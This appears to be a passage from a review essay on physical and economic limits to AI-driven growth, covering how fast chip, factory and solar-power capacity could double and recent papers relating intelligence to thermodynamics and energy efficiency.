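They also translate effective compute into capability. In recent years, a thousandfold increase has brought an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship holds, software has room for about four such jumps, better chips for two more, and more chips for another two to five. Takahashi argues that the gains may be smaller on some problems, because the computation needed to predict a complicated situation often grows exponentially with its size or with how far ahead one looks. If each further step doubles the work, 10^33 times as much computation extends a prediction by only 110 steps.

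### How fast factories could multiply

Producing 300,000 times as many chips, the unrounded figure for Earth-based energy, would take 18 doublings. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has recently doubled about once a year, and at that pace 18 doublings would take about 18 years. Each doubling also needs twice as many chip factories, power stations and mines. Building them requires extracting, refining, transporting and assembling the materials.

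In part 1 of his series, Binder calculates how long an economy's machinery would take to produce a second set of itself with today's production methods if robots and AI replaced all workers. He uses American government statistics on what each of 398 sectors of the economy buys from the others, along with data on equipment and how quickly it wears out. It would take about a year if factories ran nearly around the clock and the economy reinvested everything it made. With moderate saving, where people consume some of the output, it would take about two years.

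That pace assumes an economy already arranged for growth, with far more mining and heavy industry than today's. Binder finds that the United States would take several years to make that change. A reader objected that the most advanced chips could limit growth within a few doublings, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, so extra spending on them could compensate for the long lead times, though he had not examined the sector in detail.

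### Fruit flies and algae

Forethought researchers think growth could eventually be much faster than this. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an industry that doubles every week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines build copies of themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom.

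*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses the doubling time of fruit flies to indicate how quickly robots might multiply as they become smaller. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days. A fly senses, moves and feeds itself, so physics allows a complicated machine to reproduce that fast.

However, a fly doesn't do all the work of reproduction itself. Its larvae eat rotting fruit, where plants and yeast have already captured the energy and made the sugars and proteins. To double, industry has to include its own equivalent of those plants and yeast, because every new robot needs its share of new mines, smelters and power stations. Flies also breed at full speed only while there is food to spare. If a milligram of flies kept doubling every two days, it would weigh a trillion tonnes in under five months.

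Generation time also increases with size, rising very roughly with the fourth root of body weight across animal species. A 100-kilogram robot weighs 100 million times as much as a fly, so by this rule a population of such robots would take about 100 times as long to double, or three to ten months. A reader of *The industrial explosion* suggested avoiding this delay by breeding huge numbers of fly-sized creatures and merging them into large biological robots through metamorphosis. But metamorphosis rebuilds a single animal, and nobody knows how to make it join millions of separate ones. Factories don't grow their products from eggs, so they needn't follow the biological rule, but for the same reason the fly's doubling time is weak evidence of how fast factories could double.

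Algae are a better example in one respect because they live on sunlight and simple chemicals. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) notes that the fastest microalgae double every couple of hours, but rejects them as a model for industry because they can't generate electricity, hold a large structure together or send energy over long distances. An economy has to do all three, and these requirements make its power supply slow to reproduce.

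### The time a power supply needs to copy itself

Binder therefore estimates the growth rate from the materials. A power station must run for some time before it has produced enough energy to build a copy of itself. If this takes ten days, the energy supply can grow by at most a tenth per day, so it doubles at most about once a week. Today's large solar farms take about a year, and in his model an economy that ran on them would need about 17 months to double.

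Much of the energy in a present solar panel goes into making it last for 25 years. Binder designs one to last a single year. It is a thin plastic film with two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and machines unroll it over the ground and staple it down. With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system repays its energy in 10.4 days. He also has to count the factories. A smelter that runs for decades adds almost nothing to the energy cost of each tonne of aluminium, but if the economy doubles every few weeks, most smelters are only weeks old and have made little metal. For growth at a rate g per day, the limit is:

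10.4 × g + 154 × g^2 = 1

The first term is the direct energy and the second is the energy in the factories. The solution is g = 0.054, a doubling every 13 days. Delays from building the factories and processing the materials raise the doubling time to 16 days. Transport lengthens it further, because the energy spent on a part contributes nothing to growth while the part is in transit. Across four versions of the design, with up to twelve days of delay at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

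More intelligence could do little about some of these limits. A solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, whereas chips use millions of times the Landauer limit. The design also makes some optimistic assumptions. The light-absorbing layers are not in production on this scale, and the design requires one of the battery's catalysts to last a year, but it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

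Binder's result limits how fast one sector can grow under one design. The rest of the economy can only make growth slower, and he thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to multiply than solar panels. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder's analyses showed that such growth is possible but did very little to show how likely it is. For instance, governments or voters might not want most of the land covered in plastic film.

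The land would soon run out in any case. By Binder's figures, covering all of it would supply 6 × 10^15 watts, about 330 times the 1.8 × 10^13 watts the world uses now. That is eight or nine doublings, which at 16 days each would take less than five months. The Forethought estimate uses a 3,000-fold increase, which is about nine times larger. If 330 replaced 3,000 in that estimate, more chips on Earth would provide 4.5 orders of magnitude. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the design uses, would run short much earlier, at around 10^14 watts, though Binder expects substitutes or new sources.

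### Physical theories of intelligence

Several recent papers try to connect intelligence to physics directly, instead of starting with FLOP. Takahashi first published his in Japanese in 2018. He describes four possible outcomes: one superintelligence gains an advantage nobody can overcome, treaties or rivalry prevent this, many machines form a network that people depend on too much to switch off, or engineered machines never reach human ability. The outcome depends on six constraints, including energy efficiency, the time physical experiments take, and the speed of light. He says his purpose is not to predict the future, and he attaches no dates or probabilities to the outcomes.

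He compares the energy a brain uses per calculation, 10^-15 joules (10^16 calculations per second on 10 watts), with a physical minimum of about 10^-18 joules for a calculation on 10-bit numbers. He concludes that physics doesn't forbid an ordinary device as capable as a brain, but that going far beyond human performance on conventional computers would take a great deal of energy. His own inputs give a minimum of 10^-19 joules or less, so the gap between the brain's energy use and the physical minimum is at least ten times larger than he states.

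The speed of light limits how the last nine orders of magnitude in the Forethought estimate could be used. A machine can't respond as a whole faster than signals can cross it. Light takes about 40 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter and about 17 minutes to cross the diameter of its orbit. Computers spread around the Sun could work on an enormous number of separate problems, but they could not make quick decisions together. Takahashi infers from this limit that a machine can't increase its advantage over rivals indefinitely by copying itself.

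*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two measures of efficiency: the bits a system learns about the structure of its environment per joule, and the bits of control it has per joule. A thermostat that can reliably bring a room to either of two temperatures has one bit of control. The paper derives a limit on learning from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. A system with a fixed amount of memory must erase something old to store something new, so it can learn at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature.

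The limit applies only if one counts the energy needed to prepare the memory. Given a supply of blank memory, a reversible machine could copy information into it while releasing almost no heat. The limit also applies only to the information a system retains, so it does not cap FLOP per joule.

Present systems are too far from this limit for it to affect a forecast. GPT-3 could memorise roughly 6 × 10^11 bits, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Storing that many bits takes at least 2 × 10^-9 joules. Training GPT-3 on H100 chips at their listed peak would take 2 × 10^11 joules, or 10^20 times as much. Takahashi and Hayashi present their limit as a reference point far beyond current hardware. They also warn that test results depend on the environment the tester chooses and on which of its features the tester selects, so the results can rank systems on the same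 test but are not a universal score for intelligence.

Elija Perrier, of the University of Technology Sydney, attempts something closer to a universal score. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a weighted total of performance on a set of tasks and divides a system's power by it. To get a lower bound, he assumes that intelligence is at most a constant, α, times the number of irreversible operations the system performs:

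least watts per unit of intelligence = kT ln 2 × F / (α × τ)

Here τ is the length of time and F is the factor by which real hardware exceeds the minimum energy. Nobody has measured α, so the formula can't be used to calculate power in watts. A better algorithm raises α, and the formula doesn't limit how far. Perrier justifies the link between intelligence and irreversible operations by arguing that planning requires a system to merge possible histories and overwrite its memory. That premise is doubtful because Bennett's reversible method avoids such erasure. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the approach applies. Another of his theorems is meant to cap intelligence per watt, but as printed, its two sides have different units, so it can't be used to calculate a cap.

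Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that neither pair of measures captures which information is worth having. His example is three simple machines that see two bits, only one of which matters for choosing the right action. The first learns the bit that matters, the second memorises every combination, and the third learns only the irrelevant bit. The third stores as much as the first and uses the same energy, but its actions are no better than chance. Takahashi and Hayashi can exclude the irrelevant bit by leaving it out of their definition of the environment, but then what counts as useful depends on the tester's choice rather than on physics.

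Djordjevic also separates efficiency from capability. A model that has stopped learning gains no bits per joule, however capable it is, and a very efficient learner may be able to do only one simple thing. Converting a limit on learning per joule into a limit on learning speed requires a figure for the power supply, and converting that into a date also requires a figure for how much a machine has to learn. None of these papers gives either figure.
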